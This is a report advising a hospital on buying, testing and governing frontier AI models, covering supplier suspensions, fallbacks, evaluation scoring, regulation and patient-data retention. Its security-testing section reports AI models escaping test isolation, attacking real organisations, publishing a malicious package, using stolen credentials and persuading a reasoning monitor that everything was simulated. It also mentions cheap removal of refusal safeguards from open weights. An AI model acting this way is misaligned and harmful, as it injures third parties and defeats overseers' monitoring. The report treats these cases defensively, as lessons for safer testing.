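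The model was unchanged when customers regained access, but its new classifier flagged harmless programming work more often. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, therefore advised customers of the cloud company Vercel to set up fallback models. A hospital that switched its old software back on without checking might have found that some jobs no longer finished.

### What the episode means for a hospital

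Fable 5 had been public for three days when it became unavailable, so few hospitals can have built it into patient care. The same order in December could do more damage, because staff would have had months to build tools around the Fable models. Some health systems already rely heavily on one supplier. Anthropic's *Banner Health battles physician burnout with Claude-powered AI platform* describes a system of 33 hospitals that built a platform on Claude and opened it to more than 55,000 employees. An order like June's would cause only minor disruption if the platform can switch between models, but staff across six states could suddenly lose the platform if it depends on one.

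A customer could not have protected itself through good conduct in June, because the government's order followed a discovery by another organisation's researchers. A stronger contract might have secured a refund, but it would not have kept the model running, because Anthropic had to obey the order.

A narrower order would cause different problems. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American citizens at Tarnbrook could have kept Fable 5 while their foreign colleagues lost it. Two doctors on the same ward would then have had different tools, and the hospital would have had to check its staff's nationalities without breaking employment law. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Lifting the controls did not settle whether it had, so hospitals should not assume that June's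 order was the last.

To make a repeat less likely, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it. With a shared scale, officials might be more willing to leave a model running after a minor jailbreak, but the proposal does not oblige them to follow the score.

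### Alternatives to a single model

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, responded to the suspension by recommending systems that do not depend on any one model. Tarnbrook has three ways to do this: keep an older model from the same supplier ready, open an account with a second supplier, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. They protect against different events:

| Event | Older model, same supplier | Second American supplier | Open-weight model in-house |
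|---|---|---|---|
| Government suspends one new model | Works | Works | Works |
| Supplier suspends Tarnbrook's account | Fails | Works | Works |
| Government restricts all new American models | Probably works | Only its older models work | Works |
| Filter blocks a legitimate virology question | May give a weaker answer | Depends on its filter | Usually answers, perhaps badly |
| Tarnbrook's own server fails | Works | Works | Fails |

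An older model is the cheapest option and would have been enough in June, when Opus 4.8 stayed available. But it shares an account with the model it replaces, so losing the account would cut off access to both.

A second supplier solves that problem, but the two suppliers can fail together. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of a serious interruption in a given year, and there is also a 1% chance of a government order that stops both. Treating any two interruptions as overlapping, the chance of losing both is

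0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05² ≈ 1.25%.

The second supplier cuts the risk from about 6% to just over 1%, and the shared cause accounts for four-fifths of the remaining risk. A third American supplier would therefore help Tarnbrook much less than the second did. A shared cause is plausible because OpenAI announced its government-requested limits on GPT-5.6 on the same day as the second letter to Anthropic.

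### Chinese open-weight models

A model that runs on Tarnbrook's own computers would keep working under all of these orders. However, many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and on 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House's Homeland Security and China committees called for limits on their use. In their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairs compare the models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

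Their inquiry also shows why companies choose the models anyway. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the chairs used, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, cites faster responses as another attraction. He found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in business but more popular in highly regulated industries.

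The saving depends on volume. Suppose a server and part of an engineer's time cost Tarnbrook $180,000 a year, each request costs one cent to run in-house, and the same request costs six cents through an API. The in-house model pays for itself above

$180,000 ÷ ($0.06 − $0.01) = 3.6 million requests a year,

or about 9,900 a day. If Tarnbrook's staff send 3,000 a day, running everything in-house would cost about $125,000 a year more than using the API. Airbnb's reason for choosing open models may therefore not apply to a single hospital, which would mainly be paying for continuity and privacy.

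The chairs accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. Their warnings about the model's own behaviour matter more to a hospital. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. That would be dangerous in software that reads referral letters from strangers, although the figure does not cover Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi.

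Safeguards on downloaded weights are also easy to remove. The chairs cite an assessment in which about $4,400 of work reduced the refusal rate of Z.ai's (Zhipu's) newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. A Tarnbrook employee with access to the server could do the same. No outside developer would see the requests, so the hospital would have to keep its own logs and have someone read them.

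The law could also change, as the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow exceptions. These are only recommendations, but if they were adopted, a hospital with federal research contracts might have to remove a model it had just installed. Chinese developers are also tightening their terms, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A copy that Tarnbrook has already downloaded would keep working but gradually fall behind newer models.

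DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, while it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Tarnbrook should therefore limit the damage by keeping any open-weight model in a separate component that programmers can swap. It should also ask its software suppliers which models their products use, because a hospital that bans Chinese models could still be using one in an American company's product. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified it.

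For these reasons, an open-weight model would probably serve Tarnbrook best as a reserve for a few tasks. An American one would be good enough for sorting letters, and because it can't be withdrawn, it would be more useful in an emergency than a better model whose supplier could cut off access.

### Tarnbrook splits its contract

At renewal, Tarnbrook's chief information officer divides the $600,000 into $400,000 for the clinics, $120,000 for research and $80,000 for security, and buys each part separately:

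| | Clinical use | Research use | Security use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access route | Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's own API, with no special approval | OpenAI's biology programme, with gene therapy and virology both in the application | Anthropic's Defense Access; an outside firm for break-in tests |
| If one model stops | Opus 5 takes over approved tasks | An older OpenAI model, if the approval covers it | An Opus model and ordinary scanning tools |
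| If the account stops | A tested OpenAI model, under a separate agreement | Virology pauses; routine data analysis moves in-house | An open-weight model on an isolated computer |
| Payment | Monthly, by use | Starts when OpenAI grants access | Monthly, by use |
| Exit terms sought | Six months' notice of retirement; export of instructions and logs | Refund after a mistaken suspension; time to download results | Right to leave at a month's notice; deletion of code and scan results |

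Besides helping with continuity, using different suppliers for the clinics and the laboratories protects the clinics from the laboratories' mistakes. If the virology group forgets to update its application, OpenAI cannot withdraw the clinics' main service, because another company supplies it. The clinics' reserve does come from OpenAI, so it needs its own agreement. If OpenAI refuses to treat the two agreements as independent, Tarnbrook could use Google as the clinics' reserve instead.

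The clinics and the security team still share a supplier. If someone stole an analyst's login and Anthropic suspended the whole account, the kidney specialist would lose her model too. This is the main reason to test the clinics' backup in advance and make sure its contract covers patient data, because nobody can negotiate those terms at short notice.

The clinical fallback plan also needs to specify which tasks stop when Fable becomes unavailable. Opus 5 can take over drafting discharge letters immediately. If Tarnbrook has not already tested Opus 5 on dosing, dosing advice should wait until it has, and doctors should use the pharmacist and the reference book in the meantime. The hospital could practise by switching the clinics to the reserve for one afternoon every three months. The first exercise would probably reveal a few tools that staff had forgotten to connect.

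Research needs a different plan because there may be no substitute that can do the virologist's work. She keeps her data, scripts and partial results on Tarnbrook's own storage, so that a suspension interrupts a project but doesn't destroy it. She also avoids scheduling live-cell experiments that depend on the model being available on a particular day. The biosafety officer decides which tasks may move to the in-house model, because that model has no outside filter.

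Keeping an open-weight model in reserve for the security team has a precedent. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in when filters on American models interfered. The computer running the reserve model must have no connection to patient records or the internet, which also limits the harm if the model follows a hostile instruction in the code it reads.

The split costs Tarnbrook money because it now has several sets of terms to monitor and may lose a volume discount by placing smaller orders. A small rural hospital could get much of the protection from two of these measures, monthly payment and a tested fallback, neither of which requires the supplier to change the contract.

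## Testing a model whose answers depend on who is asking

Tarnbrook's clinics now pay for Fable 5.2, but Opus 5 will write some of the answers their doctors read. Which model answers a question depends on the subject, the account that sends it and the filter Anthropic is using at the time. Published test scores mix these conditions or leave some out, so a good score may not describe the service the clinics receive.

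### How Anthropic scored the blocked tasks

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. According to the company's notes, Fable got zero for tasks that the safeguards blocked in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs. In most other tests, the usual Opus fallback finished the blocked task, and the result counted towards Fable's score.

Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, up from 17.1% for Fable 5. Part of that rise may come from a difference in scoring, because Fable 5 got zero for blocked tasks while Fable 5.1 could still earn points on them through an Opus model. The effect is probably small, since few business tasks should trigger a biology or security filter, but Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks were blocked.

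Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, gives a better idea of how much the safeguards lower performance. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. Mythos and Fable have the same weights, so the 5.1-point gap between them comes from the safeguards and chance. Mythos leads Opus 5 by 8.6 points, but a hospital that buys Fable gets only 3.5 points of that lead.

Scores also depend on the marking scheme. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 with credit for partly finished tasks and 41.7% without it. If a model corrects a patient's drug list but fails to save the change, it may earn partial credit, though the next doctor will still see the old list. Fable 5.1 also has several effort levels, which affect how long it reasons. The default is High in Anthropic's programming tool and Medium in the chat application, so a doctor using the chat default gets less reasoning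 than a programmer using the tool's default.

Some differences between scores are too small to mean anything. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic measured 24.7% for Fable 5 and the public leaderboard listed 21.4%, a gap smaller than the standard error of around four points. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, an increase far larger than that error. Comparisons over time can also be unreliable because the test or the model's safeguards have changed. Anthropic warns that its OSWorld results are not comparable with earlier ones because the task files changed, and SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score below older ones on biology because their safeguards make them refuse more tasks.

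### A score that includes the fallback

Suppose Fable answers 90% of Tarnbrook's clinical test cases correctly, the fallback model answers 80% correctly, and the filter redirects 8% of cases. The score for the service as a whole is

0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 80% = 89.2%.

In general, if the main model has accuracy *a*, the fallback has accuracy *b*, and the filter redirects a fraction *r* of cases, then

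fallback-adjusted score = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*.

A loss of 0.8 points looks negligible, but it does not fall evenly. In infectious disease and toxicology, where the filter redirects 60% of cases in this example, the score is 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 80% = 84%. Here is how 1,000 cases could produce both results:

| | Cases | Redirected | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease and toxicology | 100 | 60 | 84 | 84% |
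| All other specialties | 900 | 20 | 808 | 89.8% |
| Whole hospital | 1,000 | 80 | 892 | 89.2% |

The infectious disease doctors would see 16 wrong answers per 100 cases instead of the 10 that the main model's score led them to expect. If Tarnbrook's programmers had forgotten to set up a fallback, the redirected cases would get no answer. The hospital's score would then be 82.8%, and 36% in these two specialties.

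The formula is accurate only if the fallback does as well on redirected cases as on the rest. It may not, because questions about rare infections and poisons could be harder than average. If Opus answered only 70% of them correctly, the score in the two specialties would drop to 78%. Tarnbrook should therefore measure the fallback on the redirected cases to find out how good its service is. It can't measure exactly how much worse the filter makes that service for patients, because the filter stops Fable from answering those cases.

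### A test protocol for Tarnbrook

The doctors and pharmacists should collect cases from their own work, remove identifying details and agree on acceptable answers before anyone runs the model. The test itself then needs six precautions:

1. Use the accounts and software that staff will use. A doctor's chat window, the hospital's API and an approved laboratory account can handle the same question differently.
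2. Start a new conversation for each case, or one blocked question could leave Opus answering all the cases that follow.
3. Record which model answered, along with its exact identifier, the time, the effort level, and any refusal or fallback.
4. Report results by specialty, with separate figures for each model and for unanswered questions.
5. Run every case several times.
6. Fix the model version, and test again when the model, the filter or the hospital's own instructions change.

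The fourth precaution needs more cases than a random sample would supply. With 100 cases in infectious disease and toxicology, a score of 84% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the hospital could not reliably distinguish it from 90%. With 400 cases, the margin is under four points. Tarnbrook could collect extra cases in these specialties and weight them by their true share when calculating the hospital-wide score.

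Repeated runs find errors that a single run misses. If the model gets a dosing question right nine times out of ten, the chance of seeing at least one mistake is 10% with one run and 65% with ten. For dangerous drugs, the report should include the worst answer as well as the average.

Fixing the version is only a partial safeguard, because an identifier such as claude-fable-5-1 specifies the model but not the filter around it. Anthropic's August update to the biology filter helped doctors, but it also made a new test necessary, because Fable began answering questions that Opus used to answer. A hospital that had checked only Opus on those subjects would have had no evidence about Fable's answers. Tarnbrook could run 50 borderline questions every night and count the fallbacks. If the count changed from the usual 30 to 10 or 45, the analyst would know to repeat the full test, even if the hospital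 had not heard about an update.

Staff will also adjust the hospital's instructions to the model until it answers the test cases correctly, so the score will overstate how well it does on other cases. SecureBio guards against a similar problem in its tests by keeping some tasks private and checking whether models do worse on them. Tarnbrook could reserve a third of its cases for retests and keep them from the people who write the instructions.

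### Reproducing an answer

A language model writes by giving each possible next word, or piece of a word, a score. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If candidate *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

For example, the model might be choosing between "reduce", with a score of 2, and "maintain", with a score of 1. It picks "reduce" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99% of the time at 0.2. Another setting, top-p, removes the least likely candidates before the draw. Researchers who wanted repeatable results used to set the temperature at or near zero.

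They can no longer do so with many of the leading models. Claude models from 4.7 onwards return an error if a program changes either setting, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an article by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that serves drug companies. OpenAI disabled the temperature setting in GPT-5.6. Customers can instead choose how intensively the model reasons, but that does not make its answers repeatable.

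The practical loss is smaller than it seems, because a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical answers. A supplier's computers may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. IntuitionLabs cites an experiment with 480 data-analysis runs on six models, in which some results led to different conclusions about the same question even at temperature zero.

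Tarnbrook can still check whether the model's behaviour is stable on average. If 18 of 20 runs recommended a lower antiviral dose in March and only 11 of 20 did so in June, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital might be able to tell from the log whether a different model had answered. But it can't recreate the exact advice a doctor saw in March by running the model again, so it has to save that advice at the time.

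When the model analyses data by writing code, the virologist is better off saving the program and rerunning it without the model. If the analysis depends on the model's judgment, such as sorting thousands of clinical notes, an open-weight model on the hospital's computers gives her more control, because nobody outside the hospital can change its weights or remove its temperature setting.

### What outside reviewers can check

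A hospital can test a model only with the access its account allows. Tarnbrook has to rely on reviewers with more access to learn how Mythos behaves with looser safeguards, or what Fable could do for someone who got past the filter. One such reviewer, SecureBio, examined Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic gave SecureBio the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material, so it could compare the company's conclusions with evidence that the public version left out.

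A company can grant access to non-public material for such a review and still receive an unfavourable verdict. METR (2026) used such material to examine another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on a subject remote from a hospital's concerns. In a February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

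When SecureBio tests a model before release, it asks the developer for two versions. One is close to what customers will get and helps predict how the product will respond to hazardous requests. The other has no safety filters or safety training and indicates what an attacker could obtain if the safeguards failed. SecureBio promises to disclose which versions it had and whether its access was sufficient. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results.

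Those disclosures are worth looking for because a figure is hard to use without them. IntuitionLabs reports that safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in a SecureBio benchmark, but it does not identify the model or filter version, so Tarnbrook cannot tell whether the figure applies to Fable 5.2.

Outsiders also struggle to confirm that safeguards are running everywhere they should be. Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors for eleven months. The Next Web reported the gap in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An evaluator who tested the public product in that period could have found a working filter and had no reason to suspect that it was off for contractors.

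Anthropic also had Mythos 5 check the draft risk report for omissions or excessive redactions by comparing it with internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes and began with a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest. Such a review can cover more internal material than an outsider usually sees, but it isn't independent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can demand an outside audit but has not done so.

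SecureBio points out that evaluators' access varies between developers, that companies often decide what the evaluators test, and that nothing obliges a developer to act on the findings. It wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model the government buys or deploys. A large hospital group could require the same testing in its tenders.

### Security tests that reached real systems

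On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability and had then entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic responded by searching its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

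The exercises were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the challenges, had misunderstood each other about internet access. According to their instructions, the models had none, but the connection was open. The models also ran without the safety classifiers that customers get, because the purpose was to measure the models' full ability.

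In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 noticed instructions telling employees to install a program that did not exist. It wrote a malicious program with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download software. The program stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure.

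In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one before it concluded that the target was real and stopped. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. But by September it had found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, and concluded that its models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make the danger clearer, the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

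None of these incidents was noticed quickly. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The fourth dated from January and came to light in August. Two of the affected organisations had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. METR has since agreed to investigate, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

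Tarnbrook would run smaller tests, but it could make the same mistake. Its security team might ask a model to break into a copy of the patient portal, and the copy might still contain a working password for the real portal. The hospital should build the test on a separate network with invented patients and new passwords, and give fictional companies names that no real company uses. Before each test, someone should try to reach the internet and the hospital's main network from the test machine, and confirm that both attempts fail.

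A model that runs on Anthropic's servers complicates this, because the test machine has to contact those servers. Tarnbrook can send that traffic through a gateway that permits only that one address. The instructions should list the machines the model may attack, but they can't replace the gateway, because a false statement about internet access was part of what went wrong.

An analyst should watch the network traffic during the test and be able to disconnect the machine. Reading the model's explanations afterwards is less reliable. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Monitors that check actions as they happen, and can block them, reliably caught the behaviour.

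Fable's ordinary safeguards would add some protection, since Anthropic found that Fable 5's security classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. An outside testing firm with looser safeguards would have less protection, so Tarnbrook should ask for evidence that the firm's test environment is isolated before the work starts. If a test needs the internet, the hospital has to limit what the model can do there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

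Clinical tests also need to be isolated. If Tarnbrook tests an agent that can enter drug orders, it should connect the agent to a copy of the record system that can't send messages. Otherwise a test prescription for an invented patient could reach a real pharmacy.

### Validation rules for devices and drug factories

Most of Tarnbrook's testing is a matter of good practice, but some uses bring legal duties. In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats patients is generally a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One exception covers some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and the software meets other conditions. The FDA revised its guidance on this exception in January 2026. A tool that summarises guidelines and cites them might qualify for the exception, while one that sets an infusion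 pump's rate by itself would not.

The manufacturer of a regulated device has the main duty to validate it. A company that built a dosing device on Fable would have to show that the device works for its intended use, and significant later changes could need a new FDA review. Under the agency's guidance on predetermined change control plans, reissued in August 2025, the manufacturer can describe in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

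Such a plan works best when the manufacturer controls the updates. Anthropic's August filter update would have reached a Fable-based device on Anthropic's schedule, and could have changed overnight which model answered a dosing question. The manufacturer would need advance notice from Anthropic, or would have to block answers from any model it had not validated. A hospital buying the device should ask which of these safeguards the manufacturer has in place.

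Device makers also have to validate the software they use in production and quality control. Since February 2026 the FDA's rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires validation before first use and, as appropriate, after changes. The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance lets companies match the amount of testing to the risk. A model that drafts training material needs much less testing than one that determines whether a batch of pacemakers has passed inspection.

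The strictest proposal is the European Commission's draft Annex 22, published in July 2025, on the use of AI by companies that make medicines. For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data, the draft would allow only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It would exclude generative AI, including large language models, from these uses, but allow it in less critical ones if a qualified person took responsibility for the output.

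Fable would fail the draft's test for critical uses on two counts. Identical questions can produce different answers, and a filter update can change which model responds. US rules contain no equivalent ban, but they require manufacturers to check automated equipment under a written programme, which would be hard to write for a service that someone else can change. If Tarnbrook's gene-therapy group makes doses for a clinical trial, it could reasonably let Fable draft the report on a failed batch for a scientist to correct. Qualified staff should still decide whether to release a batch, using laboratory tests they have validated.

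## Governing clinical data when the supplier must watch for misuse

Tarnbrook saves the advice a model gives its doctors because it can't recreate that advice by asking again, and the saved answers are patient data. Anthropic also keeps the exchanges for a while, because some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. But a hospital is supposed to let as few outsiders as possible hold its patients' records.

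### One request, from the record and back

When the kidney specialist asks about an antiviral dose, Tarnbrook's software attaches part of the patient's record, because the dose depends on age, weight, kidney function and other drugs. The software may also send the patient's address and a note about his divorce because they are in the same file. The supplier's classifiers and model process all of it. A sentence from the model's answer may end up in the patient's notes, and copies can remain with the supplier and in Tarnbrook's own log.

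In the United States, the privacy law HIPAA governs protected health information, which is identifiable patient data held by hospitals, insurers and their suppliers. A supplier that handles such data for a hospital must first sign a business associate agreement (BAA). In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the processing of health data except on listed grounds, one of which is medical care. It calls the supplier a processor, meaning a company that acts on the hospital's documented instructions. The two laws set these main duties:

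| Step | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Software selects the data | Send the minimum necessary | Send only what the purpose needs; assess high-risk uses first |
| Supplier receives them | BAA in place | Processor contract; legal basis for any transfer out of Europe |
| Supplier stores them | Access controls and logs; return or destroy at the end of the contract if feasible | Keep no longer than needed; delete or return at the end |
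| Someone reads them | Only for purposes the BAA allows | Only on the hospital's instructions, in confidence |
| Data leak | Hospital tells patients within 60 days of discovery | Hospital normally tells the regulator within 72 hours |
| Answer enters the record | Patient may see it, normally within 30 days, and ask for a correction | Patient may see it, normally within a month, and have errors corrected |

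HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule exempts disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, so Tarnbrook can send a whole chart to another hospital. An AI supplier isn't a healthcare provider, so the software should send it the kidney results but not the notes about the divorce.

A signed BAA doesn't cover everything the supplier sells. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes batch processing, stored files and code execution from its HIPAA-ready service, and the API rejects requests that use them. Tarnbrook's plan to run referral letters overnight as a cheap batch job would therefore fail, and the hospital would have to send each letter as an ordinary request. Customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the supplier doesn't keep requests and answers, can't rely on these rejections. The API may accept their requests even when they use a feature the BAA leaves out,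 so a successful request doesn't prove that the law's conditions are met.

BAA cover also depends on the subscription. According to Anthropic, an Enterprise plan has no cover until its owner switches on the HIPAA setting, which Anthropic doesn't offer on Team or individual plans. A doctor who pastes a note into a private account therefore shares it without BAA cover.

### Why developers keep requests

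Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Mythos-class models on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5. The rule applied on every platform that offered them, including cloud services. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that judges each request alone would miss this pattern. The company also wants to catch people using stolen customer logins, whose activity stands out only when compared with the account's normal traffic.

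OpenAI describes the same problem. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, imagines someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Tarnbrook's own analysts might ask both questions in their routine work, so the pattern raises suspicion but does not prove misuse.

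Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may open one for reasons such as an automated flag, and a log that they can't alter records each access. The system deletes conversations after 30 days, except flagged ones, which it can keep for up to two years.

Retention does add risk, because a thief who breaks into the supplier finds a month of traffic instead of the few requests in progress. The number stored at any time is

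requests per day × days kept.

If Tarnbrook sends 3,000 requests a day, that makes 90,000 in 30 days. If the system flagged one request in 1,000 and kept the flagged ones for two years, about 2,200 more would build up. Infectious disease and toxicology patients would probably be over-represented in the flagged requests, because their doctors' questions look most like those the safeguards are meant to detect.

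The retention rule was less of a legal barrier for American hospitals than trade press reports suggested. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* lists healthcare providers among the firms that couldn't adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. But HIPAA doesn't prohibit a supplier from storing patient data under a BAA, and Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists the HIPAA-ready API, with standard retention, as an approved route to Fable. HIPAA also allows a BAA to let the supplier use patient data for its own "proper management and administration", which plausibly covers misuse monitoring, although the regulation doesn't mention it. Many hospitals had made stricter promises in their own policies and research contracts, and those were often the main obstacle.

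The European objection is stronger. Under the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself why to process data becomes a controller for that purpose. A developer that insists on storing requests so that it can protect the public from hackers arguably becomes a controller in this way. It would then need its own legal ground for handling health data, and none of the exceptions listed in the regulation mentions the misuse of AI. A hospital could try to include the monitoring in its instructions to the developer as its own security measure. That position is easier to defend if the hospital holds the data and receives the alerts.

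### Storage that the customer holds

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic announced on 1 September, requests and answers go into the hospital's own cloud account, and the hospital can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of this traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen logins. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers, some in healthcare, helped design EFS, and that many wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff.

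EFS is now in public beta. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported its launch on 24 November. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, eligible organisations can use it on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry support is still to come. On Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the monitoring.

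| | 30-day retention | Zero data retention | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the requests | Anthropic or the cloud company | Nobody outside the hospital, once the answer is sent | The hospital, in its own cloud account |
| Who may read them | Approved reviewers, after a flag | Nobody, unless flagged | Hospital staff; the provider's automated systems |
| Patterns across requests | Detectable | Mostly lost | Detectable |
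| Fable models | Available | Only by special permission, for a limited time | Available |
| Status in December 2026 | Standard | Being replaced for Fable | Public beta |

Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Its terms state this exception for zero-retention arrangements in general, so a hospital should ask in writing whether it applies under EFS. The temporary permission to use Fable with zero retention covers a customer's internal business applications, and Anthropic reserves the right in *Covered Models* to withdraw it.

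A more pressing reason for Tarnbrook to wait is that Anthropic's BAA may not cover EFS. The BAA generally excludes beta features unless Anthropic lists them as eligible, and the list has no HIPAA entry for EFS itself. Tarnbrook would need a BAA even if it held the encryption keys. The US health department's guidance on cloud computing treats a company that stores encrypted patient data as a business associate even if it has no key, and Anthropic's systems have to read the text to search it. Until Anthropic confirms in writing that its BAA covers EFS, the HIPAA-ready API with 30-day retention is the safer choice for the clinics, even though it leaves more data with the supplier.

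EFS would also give Tarnbrook new work. An alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, contains no prompts or answers, so somebody has to open the stored conversation to judge it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must staff the alert queue. Most alerts will probably be false, for the same reason that most blocked requests are harmless. The privacy officer, rather than a security analyst, should handle alerts from the clinics, because reviewing them means reading someone's medical notes. Two people should see every alert from the laboratories, because an insider managing the queue alone could dismiss alerts about herself.

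OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the system sends OpenAI a signal about the type of activity, but staff see the content only if the customer chooses to share it. The signal lets OpenAI act against a customer that ignores its own alerts. By the end of November, both developers had a design in which the customer holds the data and software searches it for misuse, although in August Axios had presented them as diverging over retention.

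OpenAI can also declare a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag. Hospitals with OpenAI's healthcare agreement may still send patient data to the eligible services in that situation. Tarnbrook's clinics use OpenAI as their backup, so the privacy officer should decide now whether they would keep sending it patient data after such a notice.

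### When removing names is not enough

A hospital could avoid much of this dispute by de-identifying patient data before sending it. HIPAA offers two methods. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and full dates, and must not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains. Under the other method, a qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is very small.

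Software varies widely in how many identifiers it finds. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nursing notes in which a neural model trained on other hospitals' notes found 39% of the names, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Even a tool with an independent 97% chance of catching each name would remove all the names from a ten-name note only 74% of the time (0.97^10). In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that masks personal details and can run inside the hospital, but Tarnbrook would have to test it on its own notes before relying on it.

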